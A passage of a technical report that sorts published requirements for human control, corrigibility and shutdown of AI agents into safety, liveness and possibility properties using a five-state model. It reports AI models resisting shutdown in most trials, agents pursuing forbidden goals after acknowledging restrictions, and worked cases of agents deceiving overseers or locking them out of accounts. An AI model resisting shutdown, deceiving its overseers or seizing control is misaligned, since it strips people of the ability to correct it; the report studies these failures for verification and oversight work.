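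Forced recovery has two practical advantages over the mere possibility of recovery. First, it does not depend on what the AI is willing to do, so retraining an AI to refuse more often cannot take it away, though it can still fail if the AI gains abilities that the formal model left out. Second, it still holds when engineers combine systems. Alur and colleagues note that a component that could reach some state on its own may be unable to do so as part of a larger system, but if it can force that outcome whatever its surroundings do, it still can in the larger system. A stop mechanism with this guarantee keeps it when a company adds more AI agents, as long as the proof allowed for everything those agents can do.

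However, a strategy is useful only if people know enough to follow it. Suppose there are two revoke commands, one that returns authority and one that locks people out permanently, and the agent has secretly chosen which is which. The formula counts this state as recoverable because a winning strategy exists for someone who knows the agent's choice, but an engineer who doesn't know it has to guess. Alur and colleagues also study players with incomplete information, and prove that no algorithm can check formulas of their logic for all such games, although one can in a special case.

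### Is possibility worth requiring?

Lamport thinks that nobody should want a possibility property as a correctness requirement. In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport argues that it is not interesting that a system might produce the right answer. It should never produce a wrong answer, and it should eventually produce the right one. For example, a cash machine must pay out if a bank customer presses the right buttons. Requiring only that the customer be able to withdraw money is too weak because, as Lamport points out, even someone without an account could get money out if a meteorite hit the machine.

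Lamport concluded that verifying possibility properties, which state that something can happen, can reveal mistakes in a specification. He came to this view after learning, to his surprise, that the computer scientist Bob Kurshan regularly verified them. For example, a model of a cash machine is wrong if customers can never press a button. But in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport writes that knowing something might happen is of almost no practical use without knowing how probable it is.

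This objection is convincing against AG EF h, because an AI in C that would agree to return authority once in a billion years satisfies that formula. It is less convincing against forced recovery, because no probability is involved if humans can regain authority whenever they choose.

Lamport's version of the requirement also comes close to forced recovery. For human control, "if the customer presses the right buttons, the machine must pay out" becomes G(r → F h), meaning that whenever humans request authority, they eventually have it. If humans can also make that request by their own move from every reachable state, they can force recovery. The designers of a cash machine can take this condition for granted, because the machine doesn't control whether customers can press its buttons. An AI agent, however, may control the accounts and messages people would use to make their request. Their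 ability to make it then depends partly on the system, so it should be included in the requirements as well as checked in the model.

Another reason to require options is that people may have good reasons not to use them. An engineer who is happy with an agent's work may leave it in charge for years, and a rule that authority must return would interrupt the work for no benefit. She still wants to be able to change her mind. Some published definitions of corrigibility (roughly, an AI's openness to correction) and non-obstruction (roughly, an AI not getting in the way of what people want) are also about keeping such options open.

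Popular tools do not support these requirements well. Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026), by a consultant who specifies software mathematically, treats possibility as a third class of properties beside safety and liveness. His favourite example is someone who cannot shut down a computer because the system preferences keep interrupting. He considers possibility less useful than the other two classes, but notes that Alloy and TLA+, the tools he mainly uses, cannot express it directly.

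Users of these tools can still check whether a system can ever reach S, using the method Lamport recommends for mutual exclusion. This method cannot check whether reaching S is always possible, and if there are several starting states, it shows only that S can be reached from at least one of them. The author suspects that engineers rarely notice possibility properties because their tools cannot check them. Tools for branching-time logic can check AG EF h directly, so a team that wants to verify it for a finite model can use one of those.

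## How a world model turns recovery into a condition on states

A tool can check whether humans can always regain authority by starting from the states in which they already hold it and working backwards. This produces a list of recoverable states. Operators can look up whether the current state is on the list, without reasoning about possible futures while the system runs.

### Working backwards from human authority

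Let H be the set of states in which h ("humans hold decision authority over the system now") is true. For any set of states X, let pre(X) be the set of states with at least one move into X. For cooperative recovery, where the AI may help, the computation is

R₀ = H, Rᵢ₊₁ = H ∪ pre(Rᵢ).

It stops when a round adds nothing. In the five-state model, it goes as follows:

1. R₀ = {S, O}, the states in which humans hold authority.
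2. R₁ = {S, O, D, C}, because D (delegated) and C (consent-dependent) can both lead to S.
3. R₂ = {S, O, D, C}, because the only move from L (locked out) leads back to L. Nothing has changed, so the computation stops.

Each Rᵢ contains exactly the states from which some path leads to human authority within i steps. A model with n states needs at most n rounds, since every round but the last adds at least one state.

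For forced recovery, a round adds a state only if humans have a move there that leads into the set no matter what the AI does. This rule adds D, where a recall always works, but not C, where the AI can refuse. The result is {S, O, D}.

"The system always stays in the recoverable set" is an invariant, and therefore a safety property, because a run violates it as soon as it reaches a state outside the set. A model satisfies AG EF h exactly when every reachable state is in the cooperative set, so for a fixed model this possibility property becomes a condition on single states. The list of recoverable states is valid only for that model, so developers have to compute it again if they retrain the AI.

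The run S D C L shows how much the choice of requirement matters:

| Requirement | S | D | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the forced set {S, O, D} | holds so far | holds so far | violated | violated |
| Stay in the cooperative set {S, O, D, C} | holds so far | holds so far | holds so far | violated |
| Never lack authority for more than two steps in a row | holds so far | holds so far | holds so far | violated |
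| Always regain authority eventually (G F h), judged without a model | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

An observer who has the model knows at the first step in L that humans will never regain authority, and therefore that the last requirement is refuted. Without the model, the observer could never conclude this, even after a million steps in L.

The forced version is violated while the AI could still agree to return authority. It therefore also rules out the run S D C S S …, in which the AI does agree. That seems right if the aim is to avoid depending on the AI's goodwill. The cooperative version rules out only runs in which recovery has become impossible. Detecting such a violation may help an investigator, but it comes too late for the operator to regain control.

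The two-step deadline raises the alarm at L only by coincidence. It would also raise a false alarm on S D D D, which is recoverable. A 1,000-step deadline would avoid that false alarm but delay the lockout alarm by 998 steps.

### From rounds to deadlines

A state's recovery time, in steps, is the number of the round in which it joins the set. Suppose recalling a coding agent during a database migration starts a rollback that goes through two states before authority returns. Round 1 of the forced computation adds ordinary delegation and the second rollback state, round 2 adds the first rollback state, and round 3 adds the migration itself. A recall therefore always restores authority within three steps.

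This gives a drafter a reason to choose k = 3 in "every stop request takes effect within k steps", at least if these are the only states in which someone can make a request. With k = 2, the agent would miss the deadline whenever someone recalled it during a migration, while k = 10 would allow seven more steps than it needs. To convert the deadline into seconds, engineers need to know how long a step can last.

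Only the forced computation justifies a deadline like this. The cooperative recovery time is the fastest possible return, so no design can guarantee a faster one, but the actual return may take much longer. For example, C has a cooperative recovery time of one step, but the AI can refuse forever.

Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, study two problems about systems that have "safe" states and "bad" states and may pass through others in between. The explicit resilience problem is whether the system can get from every reachable bad state to a safe one within a given number of steps k. The bounded resilience problem is whether any such k exists. For human control, the safe states could be those where h is true and the bad states those where it is false.

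If a return is always possible in a finite model, then some fixed number of steps k is always enough, because the shortest way back never visits a state twice. An infinite model may have no such k. Suppose an agent can give other programs any number of permissions, each step adds or revokes one permission, and humans have authority only when none are left. A return is always possible, but revoking n permissions takes n steps, so no single k is enough. The backward computation adds one more state in every round and never stops.

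Both problems are undecidable in general. Özkan and Würdemann show that they become decidable for "strongly well-structured" systems, in which states have a suitable order and a larger state can match every step of a smaller one. The safe set must also be closed upwards, meaning that adding things to a safe state leaves it safe, and the bad set must be closed downwards. Under these conditions the backward computation always stops, even with infinitely many states. For example, "at least one engineer has a working key" is closed upwards, because it stays true when keys are added. The theorem does not cover the example above because "no program holds a permission" is not closed upwards.

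The method also needs a finite description of the reachable states, which Özkan and Würdemann call a strong but reasonable assumption. Without it, they can still sometimes find lower and upper bounds on k.

They tested a prototype on a supply chain with a warehouse and two shops, to find how quickly all three could have stock again after a purchase or a warehouse accident. A simple plan always takes 17 steps, but the program found that even the worst case needs only six. This is cooperative recovery, since it requires only that some favourable sequence of events exist. The six-step limit would not hold if customers kept emptying the shops.

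Others have studied recovery against an opponent. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (2012) separates the moves that a controller can choose from those it cannot. It constructs a strategy that copes with up to k failures, and the construction takes time proportional to k and to the size of the system. But that size can be a problem. In *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience*, Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024) study planning problems described by rules instead of a list of every state. The planner must find a plan that survives any disruption, replanning after each one. Each additional disruption moves the problem two levels up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that computer scientists expect to get harder at each level.

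### Checking "eventually" by looking for loops

The recoverable sets show whether humans could regain authority. A tool can check whether they will by looking for loops. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) uses the fact that a finite model can run forever only by revisiting states. If the model can violate a liveness property, it can do so with a lasso-shaped run, which has a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

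Their method adds memory to the model so that it can save a copy of its state at one point in the run. The tool tries every possible point. A flag records whether the required event has happened. If the model returns to the saved state and the event has not happened, the tool has found a violation. This turns the liveness property into a safety property of the enlarged model, which is that it never completes such a loop.

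For G F h, the flag should record only whether h has been true since the copy was saved, because a return to human authority before the loop began doesn't make h true infinitely often. In the five-state model, the tool can save the first D in the run S D D. The next state is D again, and h has been false since the save, so the model allows the run S D D D … and doesn't satisfy G F h.

This is consistent with the rule that no prefix can refute G F h. If a real system has gone through S D D, the engineer may still recall the agent at the next step. The loop shows that not every run of the model satisfies G F h, but it doesn't show whether the current run will.

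The tool can also account for fairness assumptions, each of which adds another flag. If engineers assume that people keep recalling the agent, the loop at D no longer counts, but a loop at C in which the AI refuses every recall still does.

The memory enlarges a model with n states to 2n(n + 1) states, which is 60 for the five-state model and about two trillion for a model with a million states. Tools that handle whole sets of states at once often perform better than this growth would lead one to expect. Biere and colleagues tested the method on the part of the FireWire standard in which connected devices elect a leader. On the largest correct version, the method took 1,376 seconds, compared with 357 for an ordinary liveness check. However, it can find the shortest possible violation, and it works with tools that can check only safety properties.

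*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) still uses the method because many hardware-checking tools do not support liveness directly. In *Avoiding the Shoals*, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues instead replace one liveness check with a series of safety checks, and use each violation they rule out to narrow the search.

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* also points out that including a counter in the state makes loops harder to detect. The tool recognizes a loop only when the program returns to the same counter value as well as the same place in the code. An AI agent with a growing log or memory poses a similar problem because the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice. Engineers can leave the log out of the model only if its contents don't affect what the agent can do next.

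### Acting before recovery becomes impossible

An alarm at C comes too late for people who want to be able to insist on regaining authority. If the agent spends more than one step in D, it has a chance to take over the accounts. To be sure of staying in {S, O, D}, humans would therefore have to recall it after a single step in D, which would make delegation almost useless.

A "safety filter" checks each action an AI proposes and replaces the action if it would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A filter that detects an attempted takeover before it happens can recall the agent at that moment and otherwise let it work all night.

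Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built such filters for agents based on language models. Failure in their tests meant a car crash or an overspent budget, not a loss of human authority. For each state, the filter estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failing. In a driving simulation where the filter did all the driving, a version that received only text descriptions reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, and a version with direct access to the simulator's state did so in 85.2%.

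The timing of the alarm also mattered in the experiments. One recovery policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove all the time. But it hardly helped when it took over only after an alarm from a monitor that predicted one step ahead, because by then a crash was often unavoidable. In human control, a monitor that checks only for L would have the same weakness.

The text-based filter overestimated how well its recovery policy could avoid crashes. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which that policy then failed to avoid one. Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are safe, and many tasks for AI agents don't have one.

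*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses a similar idea to repair a controller before deployment. A program checks the states the controller could reach for failures. If it finds one, it searches for a different action just before the failure. If no action helps, for example because a car is already going too fast to brake, it goes back another step and searches again. It then changes the controller only where necessary. The program repaired controllers for three simulated tasks, including driving and docking.

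These methods compute states from which a machine can avoid an accident. To apply them to human control, one would have to define failure as leaving the forced set and specify which moves belong to humans and which to the AI. The filter would also have to be outside the AI's control, or the AI could disable it and then take over the accounts.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose engineers add a move from L to S to the five-state model because they keep an emergency key in a safe. The key has expired, so the move is not actually possible. In the model, L now joins the cooperative set, so every state looks recoverable and the cooperative alarm can never sound. The forced set becomes {S, O, D, L}, since using the key would not require the AI's consent. The forced alarm still sounds at C, where the AI could keep the system forever. But an operator who checked only the current state would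 conclude that the move from C to L had improved the situation.

A missing move can be just as misleading, as in the variant that leaves out the move to L.

For forced recovery, engineers can at least choose which way to err. They can let the AI in the model do anything the real AI might be able to do, and include a human recovery move only if someone has tested it. Errors from these choices can only remove states from the forced set. Engineers still have to include careless human moves, such as delegating too much, when they work out which states the system can reach.

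Cooperative recovery is harder to treat cautiously. Kresse and colleagues' program deliberately allows more behaviour than the real system has. That is the right precaution for proving that a car never crashes, but a proof that a return is possible might rely on a way back that the real system doesn't have.

Some researchers now compute safe sets inside world models learned by neural networks instead of models written by engineers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with models that learn from data such as camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. In one example, the training data did not show a robot entering a certain failure region. The learned model predicted that the robot would "teleport" from that region to a safe state,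 which made the safety filter overestimate the robot's safety.

This is the same mistake as the expired key, and it seems likely to recur in learned models of human control, because their training data will rarely include a real lockout. *When World Models Lie* (2026) mentions the remedy of treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Its own method compares the model's predictions with what happens and becomes more conservative as the errors grow. However, an error about lockout may not show up until people are already locked out.

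A model can also assume that recovery is possible. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose a framework for supervising AI agents and prove that their supervising program always has a permitted action. The proof assumes that a kill switch is available in every state. Anyone who wants to know whether humans can regain authority would need to check that assumption. They treat the stronger claim, that the agent can stay within its limits without the kill switch, as a hypothesis to test later.

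Even a correct model is of limited use if operators cannot tell which state the system is in. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a learned model can represent a safe state and an unsafe one identically, in which case a filter has to treat them alike. Suppose an operator cannot see who controls the accounts, so D and C look the same. If the operator treats both as safe, the alarm will miss C. If the operator treats both as unsafe, only S and O remain, and "always stay in the forced set" becomes "humans hold authority at every moment", which forbids delegation.

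The model may also have too many states to list. A model built from 100 independent yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Tools can sometimes describe huge sets of states with short formulas, but Kresse and colleagues note that computing exactly which states make failure unavoidable can still be infeasible.

For human control, engineers may only need to model permissions, not the AI's reasoning. Twenty yes-or-no facts about who can change which password, revoke which account or switch off which server give about a million states, which a computer can easily search. The model would treat the AI as willing to use every permission it has, so engineers would not have to predict its choices. But the model would miss any route to authority outside the listed permissions, such as an unknown software flaw or an engineer whom the AI persuades to hand over a password.

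## Published definitions of control and shutdown, clause by clause

Published definitions of human control rarely include a world model, and most mix clauses of different classes. Within one definition, a log may be enough to show that one clause was violated but not another, and a third clause may not be about runs at all.

Among the authors cited below, only Allegrini and colleagues sorted their own requirements into safety, liveness and other classes. This report classifies the other requirements by applying the definitions of safety, liveness and possibility to their published wording, which sometimes allows more than one reading.

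### Corrigibility as behaviour and as incentive

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four minimum criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
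4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Tolerance is a safety property, because one obstructed attempt violates it. The repair criterion is a liveness property, because it sets no deadline and a repair or a report could always come later. The word "tends" weakens it further, since an agent that tends to repair things may sometimes fail to. The fourth criterion is a possibility property, because it concerns what programmers could do. Its stronger form requires that programmers can always force a shutdown through their own actions. An agent that nobody ever tries to turn off could violate this criterion without leaving any trace in its log.

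The second criterion forbids attempts to manipulate or deceive, so checking it requires knowing the agent's intentions. If states recorded those intentions, a single attempt to deceive would violate the criterion. A log of messages can show that a statement was false, but not that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Judging manipulation by its effects doesn't solve the problem, because that requires knowing what the programmers would have done if they hadn't been manipulated.

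Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for an agent that maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. For example, the function must not give the agent an incentive to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, or to cause them to press it. These conditions apply to the function, not to runs, and checking them means comparing the expected scores of different actions.

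Suppose people will press the button with probability 50%, and the agent's task is worth 10 if they don't. By deceiving them at a cost of 1, the agent can reduce the probability to 10%. If shutting down after a press is worth c, then:

- leaving people alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The system gains from deception if c is below 7.75. If another action also reduces the payoff without a press by 1, but raises the probability of a press to 90%, the system gains from that action if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that setting the value of shutdown too low or too high creates bad incentives like these. In their simplest model, they avoid both problems by making shutdown worth as much as the best outcome without a press, which is 10 here. However, none of the proposals they examined met all five conditions.

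An agent with c = 5 that has no means of deceiving anyone could produce the same runs as an agent with c = 10. No trace property, and no property of the whole set of runs, can distinguish them. Soares and colleagues care about the difference because they think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since a more capable successor might find a way.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

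In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a version of corrigibility by behaviour and its consequences instead of by incentives. They argue that this version is easier to test because the tester does not need access to the agent's internals. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that users don't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after they do.

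Carey and Everitt's definition, "shutdown instructability", has three parts. The first, obedience, requires that if someone requests a shutdown, the agent and any agents it created shut down with probability 1. They define this by intervention. In effect, they insert a request into the model, whatever the user would have chosen, and look at what the agent does. They also define a weaker version, obedience "on distribution", which considers only requests that users actually make.

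The weaker version is an ordinary trace property. The paper's model has a single request and a single outcome, so one run with a request and no shutdown refutes it. But a chatbot that persuades every user to keep talking satisfies it, because no run contains a request. The stronger version can't be satisfied this way. It can also be treated as a safety property, but of a larger system in which a request can arrive whatever the chatbot has said. A test request can refute it, as long as the chatbot responds as it would to a real one.

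The second part, vigilance, requires the human to request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better on average than letting the agent continue. The outcome of a single run can't confirm or refute vigilance. Suppose continuing has a 99% chance of a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of a loss of 50, while shutting down is worth 0. Continuing is worth 0.49 on average, so a human who allows it is vigilant even if the loss occurs. If the chance of loss is 3%, continuing is worth −0.53 on average, and allowing it is not vigilant even if no loss occurs.

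The third part, caution, requires that shutting the agent down cause no loss on average. Without it, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even a vigilant human would then have no reason to ask it to shut down. Caution is also about an average, and it depends on what would happen if the agent shut down, even in cases where it does not.

Together, the three parts guarantee that the agent benefits the human on average. Whenever shutdown would be better, the vigilant human asks for it and the obedient agent complies. The agent therefore does at least as well as an immediate shutdown, which the caution requirement ensures does no harm. The definition still allows some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

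An alternative definition, "shutdown alignment", requires an agent to shut down whenever it should, with or without a request. An agent can satisfy this definition even if its user has no control over it. For example, it might manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user says, but still shut down at the right times because it has worked out what the user values. Non-obstruction roughly requires that the AI not leave people less able to get what they want. Like vigilance and caution, it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

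### A meter for gradual loss of control

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends corrigibility to many rounds of interaction between an AI and a human. Until shutdown, four conditions apply in every round:

- C1: if either side chooses "off", the system shuts down and stays off.
- C2: the AI never disables, hides or presses the off-switch, and never increases the expected loss of control compared with doing nothing.
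- C3: every agent it creates satisfies C1 to C3.
- C4: within these limits, it does its task as well as possible.

C1 and the first half of C2 are safety properties. C3 extends them to other agents, so a log has to cover those agents too. C4 instead compares the AI's behavior with every other way it could have behaved, so refuting it requires finding a permitted way of doing the task better.

The second half of C2 uses a "control meter", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much control humans have lost. Each action raises the meter by an amount that the designer sets according to the action's risk, and random noise moves it up or down. Noise may have caused any single rise, so one rise does not show that the condition was violated. But the model includes the designer's numbers, so within the model the condition can be checked for each action, which must not be riskier than doing nothing.

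The definition is this strict because a rule that allowed each action to raise the meter by 0.01 would let it go from 0 to 1 in 100 actions, none of which looks serious. But the amounts are never negative, so no action can be expected to lower the meter. The definition therefore limits how much control humans lose but doesn't require that they regain any.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the probability that the meter ever passes a given level while the AI behaves as designed. This limit is very weak, at 99.9% for a level of 0.5 and 100 rounds.

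All four conditions apply only up to a fixed last round, so a complete record eventually exists. The paper also proves that, without such a limit, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether the agent will ever violate the conditions.

### Shutdown before a catastrophe

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with any kind of request and limits the first two clauses to specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down.

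For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. If c stands for those circumstances, r for a shutdown request and o for "the AI is off", the first clause is G((r ∧ c) → F o). This clause is a liveness property, so an agent could satisfy it by shutting down after the catastrophe. The paper's introduction has a better description of the problem, under which people must be able to shut agents down "before" they cause a catastrophe. A rule that no catastrophe may occur between a request and the shutdown is a safety property.

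Even so, c is a statement about what would happen. If the agent shuts down, its run does not show whether a catastrophe would have followed. If it refuses to shut down, the clearest proof that the clause applied is the catastrophe. Judging whether the clause applies without waiting for a catastrophe requires a world model.

The choice of circumstances also affects which results count as violations. In a 2026 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen AI models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models that have since been replaced by newer ones, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When told to comply, o3 resisted in 2% of trials, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Resisting despite that instruction violates Thornley's first clause, if an instruction counts as pressing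 a button. It does not violate the catastrophic version, because solving more mathematics problems would not have caused a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes this point in arguing that the experiment offers only limited support for fears of existential risk.

### Rules for deployed agents

Under the Singapore principle of interruptibility, people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The natural reading is that pausing, redirecting and stopping are available in every state, which is a safety property.

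Reversal is a harder case. The ability to reverse an action is a possibility property, meaning that a way back exists. If people must always have a way back, the agent may never do anything irreversible, even with approval. Taken literally, the principle rules out sending an email that nobody can recall. A practical version would need an exception for approved actions.

"Cannot tamper" is simpler than "can stop". An agent cannot tamper if no run it could produce contains tampering. The system then satisfies the safety property G ¬(the agent tampers), which a single act of tampering would refute. Whether the property holds depends on which runs the model includes. "Cannot" requires a model of everything the agent's permissions allow, which might contain many runs with tampering even if a model of what the agent has learned to do contains none.

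Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment, meaning training AI to follow human preferences and rules, does not guarantee that people can control an agent while it is running. They propose five properties:

- Authority: higher-priority instructions reliably win over lower-priority ones.
- Interruptibility: the agent stops in time when told to, and does not continue by another route or through another agent.
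- Runtime enforceability: the system can block prohibited actions during use.
- Persistence: restrictions stay in force over long tasks and many exchanges.
- Auditability: the system logs events that matter for control.

All five clauses can be written as safety properties, but some need details that the definitions leave open. "In time" needs a specified number of steps. Persistence needs a rule for when a restriction ends, such as "the agent complies until people lift the restriction, or forever if they never do". Auditability needs a second source of evidence, since a log cannot show which events are missing from it. "Reliably" could mean "always", so that one failure refutes the clause. It could also mean "nearly always", and then testers have to measure a failure rate.

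Li and colleagues measured how often agents failed to yield to a safety or control condition on 900 high-risk tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, failed in 63% of them. Two kinds of added safeguards reduced this only to 58% and 59%. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the forbidden goal by other means. Such a run violates persistence if the restriction covered the goal as well as the specific action. The failures included answers that gave useful help with a harmful plan, so the rate does not measure only how often agents ignored an order to stop.

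Article 14 of the EU AI Act combines several classes of property. The requirement that people be able to use a stop button is a safety property if it means the button is always available. The requirement to halt in a safe state has no deadline, so it is a liveness property. People must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A person can easily disregard a recommendation, but if the output is a payment that an agent has already made, only reversing it helps.

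A technical standard could supply the missing details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standard on human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies hoped to finish it by the end of the year. If the standard sets a time limit for halting, a log can show when a system has failed to meet it. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. Drift is a particular problem for clauses about what people are able to do, because evidence for them depends on a model of the system, which may no longer fit once the system's behaviour has changed.

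### Temporary and permanent loss of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that many writers describe the loss of control without saying what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals would not come about anyway. For example, humanity can count on the sunrise but does not control it. People must also be able to change their goals later.

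This is a possibility property. For each goal g that people might set, it requires that they have a way to bring about g from every reachable state, written AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩F g. The formula leaves out the probability that "reliably" adds. Because people must be able to change goals, the condition has to cover alternatives as well as the current goal. A company that could only continue its present plan would not be in control, even if the plan was going well.

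People can lose control in this sense even while h, "humans hold decision authority over the system now", is true. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI. If the people who made it directed every step, h was true throughout, yet the courts lost some of their ability to achieve their goals. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. Chin and colleagues therefore ask who is in control, and at what level.

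Stix and colleagues (2025) propose describing loss of control by its severity and persistence. A 2026 publication by Bengio and others, probably the International AI Safety Report, describes it as AI systems operating outside human control. In the five-state model, that description could apply to D (delegated), C (consent-dependent) and L (locked out), or only to the states from which humans cannot force a return. Because it does not specify whether humans can force a return, it does not distinguish delegating control for a night from being locked out.

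Persistence comes closer to making this distinction, but a record shows only how long a loss has lasted so far. The same is true of severity, since the damage to date may not be all of it. Suppose humans lost authority over an agent 30 days ago and still lack it. The following claims sound similar but need different evidence:

| Claim on day 30 | Formula from day 30 on | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
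|---|---|---|---|
| The loss has lasted 30 days | None, because it concerns the past | The record | The record |
| The loss is temporary | F h | A return to human authority | No record alone |
| The loss will last forever | G ¬h | No record alone | A return to human authority |
| Humans can no longer regain authority | AG ¬h | A proof from a world model | A return, or a model that contains a way back |

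Once humans regain authority, the prefix of events up to that point shows that the loss was temporary, and nothing that happens later can change this. The claim that humans can no longer regain authority is true only if they don't regain it in any possible continuation.

The last two claims also differ from each other, since an engineer who leaves an agent in D forever could still end the delegation at any time. Warnings about permanent loss of control usually concern the last claim.

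The formula F G ¬h means that humans will one day lose authority for good. If humans regained authority on day 31, that would refute the claim that this loss is permanent, but not the general prediction, because the permanent loss might come later.

### Thirty properties that their authors sorted

Allegrini and colleagues wrote 16 of their 30 properties for the host agent, which divides a request into sub-tasks and distributes the work, and the other 14 for the sub-tasks. They classified 12 of the 30 as liveness, 10 as safety, 3 as transition constraints, 2 as fairness, 2 as reachability and 1 as completeness.

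Alpern and Schneider's definitions agree with the first two groups but split the rest between safety and liveness. The transition constraints restrict what may come directly after a failure or a scheduled retry. They are safety properties because two consecutive states are enough to show a violation. The completeness property is a liveness property because it requires that every request eventually lead to a plan or a clarification. The fairness properties are also liveness properties because they require that every call to an outside agent or tool eventually get a response, although Allegrini and colleagues partly treat them as assumptions about those agents and tools. The totals are 15 liveness properties, 13 safety properties and 2 possibility properties.

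Few of the 30 properties concern human control. In the model, a user can cancel a sub-task at various points, and one safety property requires that a cancelled sub-task stay cancelled. But no property requires that a user's request to cancel take effect.

Some of the liveness properties conflict with a user's ability to cancel sub-tasks. One requires every sub-task in the "dispatching" state to eventually be in progress. A separate property requires cancelled sub-tasks to stay cancelled, so together the two forbid cancelling a sub-task while the host agent is dispatching it. A sub-task that is ready to go to an outside agent can't be cancelled either, because another liveness property requires it to eventually be dispatched. Adding "or cancelled" to these liveness properties would fix this, and Allegrini and colleagues did so in some of the others.

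HP15, one of the reachability properties, has a formula that is weaker than its description. The description is that a reply to the user is "always possible", but the formula, EF(reply), requires only that some run from the starting state contain a reply. The formula for "always possible" would be AG EF(reply), which requires that a reply be reachable from every state the system can get into.

Allegrini and colleagues warn about loops in which two agents keep delegating a task to each other. Suppose the host agent may either answer a request or get stuck in such a loop. EF(reply) is true, because the host agent could answer the first request. AG EF(reply) is false, because no reply is possible once the loop has started. The paper's explanation of reachability mentions getting from the current state to the goal without inescapable loops, so the stronger formula, AG EF(reply), seems to be the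 intended one.

Another of their properties, HP1, requires every request to eventually get a reply, which rules out this loop. But the missing AG still matters, because a host agent that answers one request and then never accepts another satisfies both HP1 and EF(reply). It violates AG EF(reply), since no reply is possible after the first.

The formula as written, EF(reply), is still a useful check. It rules out a host agent that satisfies HP1 without ever replying because it can never receive a request. One observed reply is enough to confirm EF(reply), whereas no run can confirm AG EF(reply). The other reachability property, HP16, has the same mismatch between its wording and its formula.

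The same slip would be serious in a rule about human control. The full five-state model satisfies EF h at the start because its runs begin in S (supervised), where humans hold authority. If "humans can regain authority" is written as EF h, a supplier could therefore prove it for a system that can lock them out permanently.

### The clauses side by side

In the table, d stands for "the switch is disabled", v for "the stop action is available", X for "in the next state" and E for an expected value. U is the agent's utility function in the row for Soares and colleagues and the human's utility in the rows for Carey and Everitt. "Forced" means humans can bring about the result by their own moves, whatever the AI does. Where a clause has several readings, the table gives the most literal one.

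| Source | Clause in brief | Formula | Class | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Tolerate correction | G ¬(AI obstructs an attempt) | Safety | One obstructed attempt |
| | Do not attempt to deceive | G ¬(AI attempts to deceive) | Safety, if states record intentions | Evidence of one attempt |
| | Repair or report broken safety measures | G(d → F(¬d ∨ reported)) | Liveness | No record alone |
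| | Preserve the ability to shut it down | AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩F o | Possibility (forced) | A model in which the AI can block shutdown forever |
| | No incentive to prevent a button press | E(U) if it prevents a press ≤ E(U) if it does not | Not about runs | A calculation showing that prevention pays |
| Carey and Everitt | Obedience | Probability of o is 1 after a forced request | Safety, if the model includes forced requests | One forced request without a shutdown |
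| | Vigilance | (Continuing is worse on average) → r | Comparison of averages | A model, or strong evidence from many runs |
| | Caution | E(U) ≥ 0 after a forced shutdown | Average | A model, or strong evidence from many runs |
| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | C1: shut down on request and stay off | G(r → X o) ∧ G(o → X o) | Safety | Two consecutive states |
| | C2: leave the switch alone | G ¬(AI disables, hides or presses it) | Safety | One such move |
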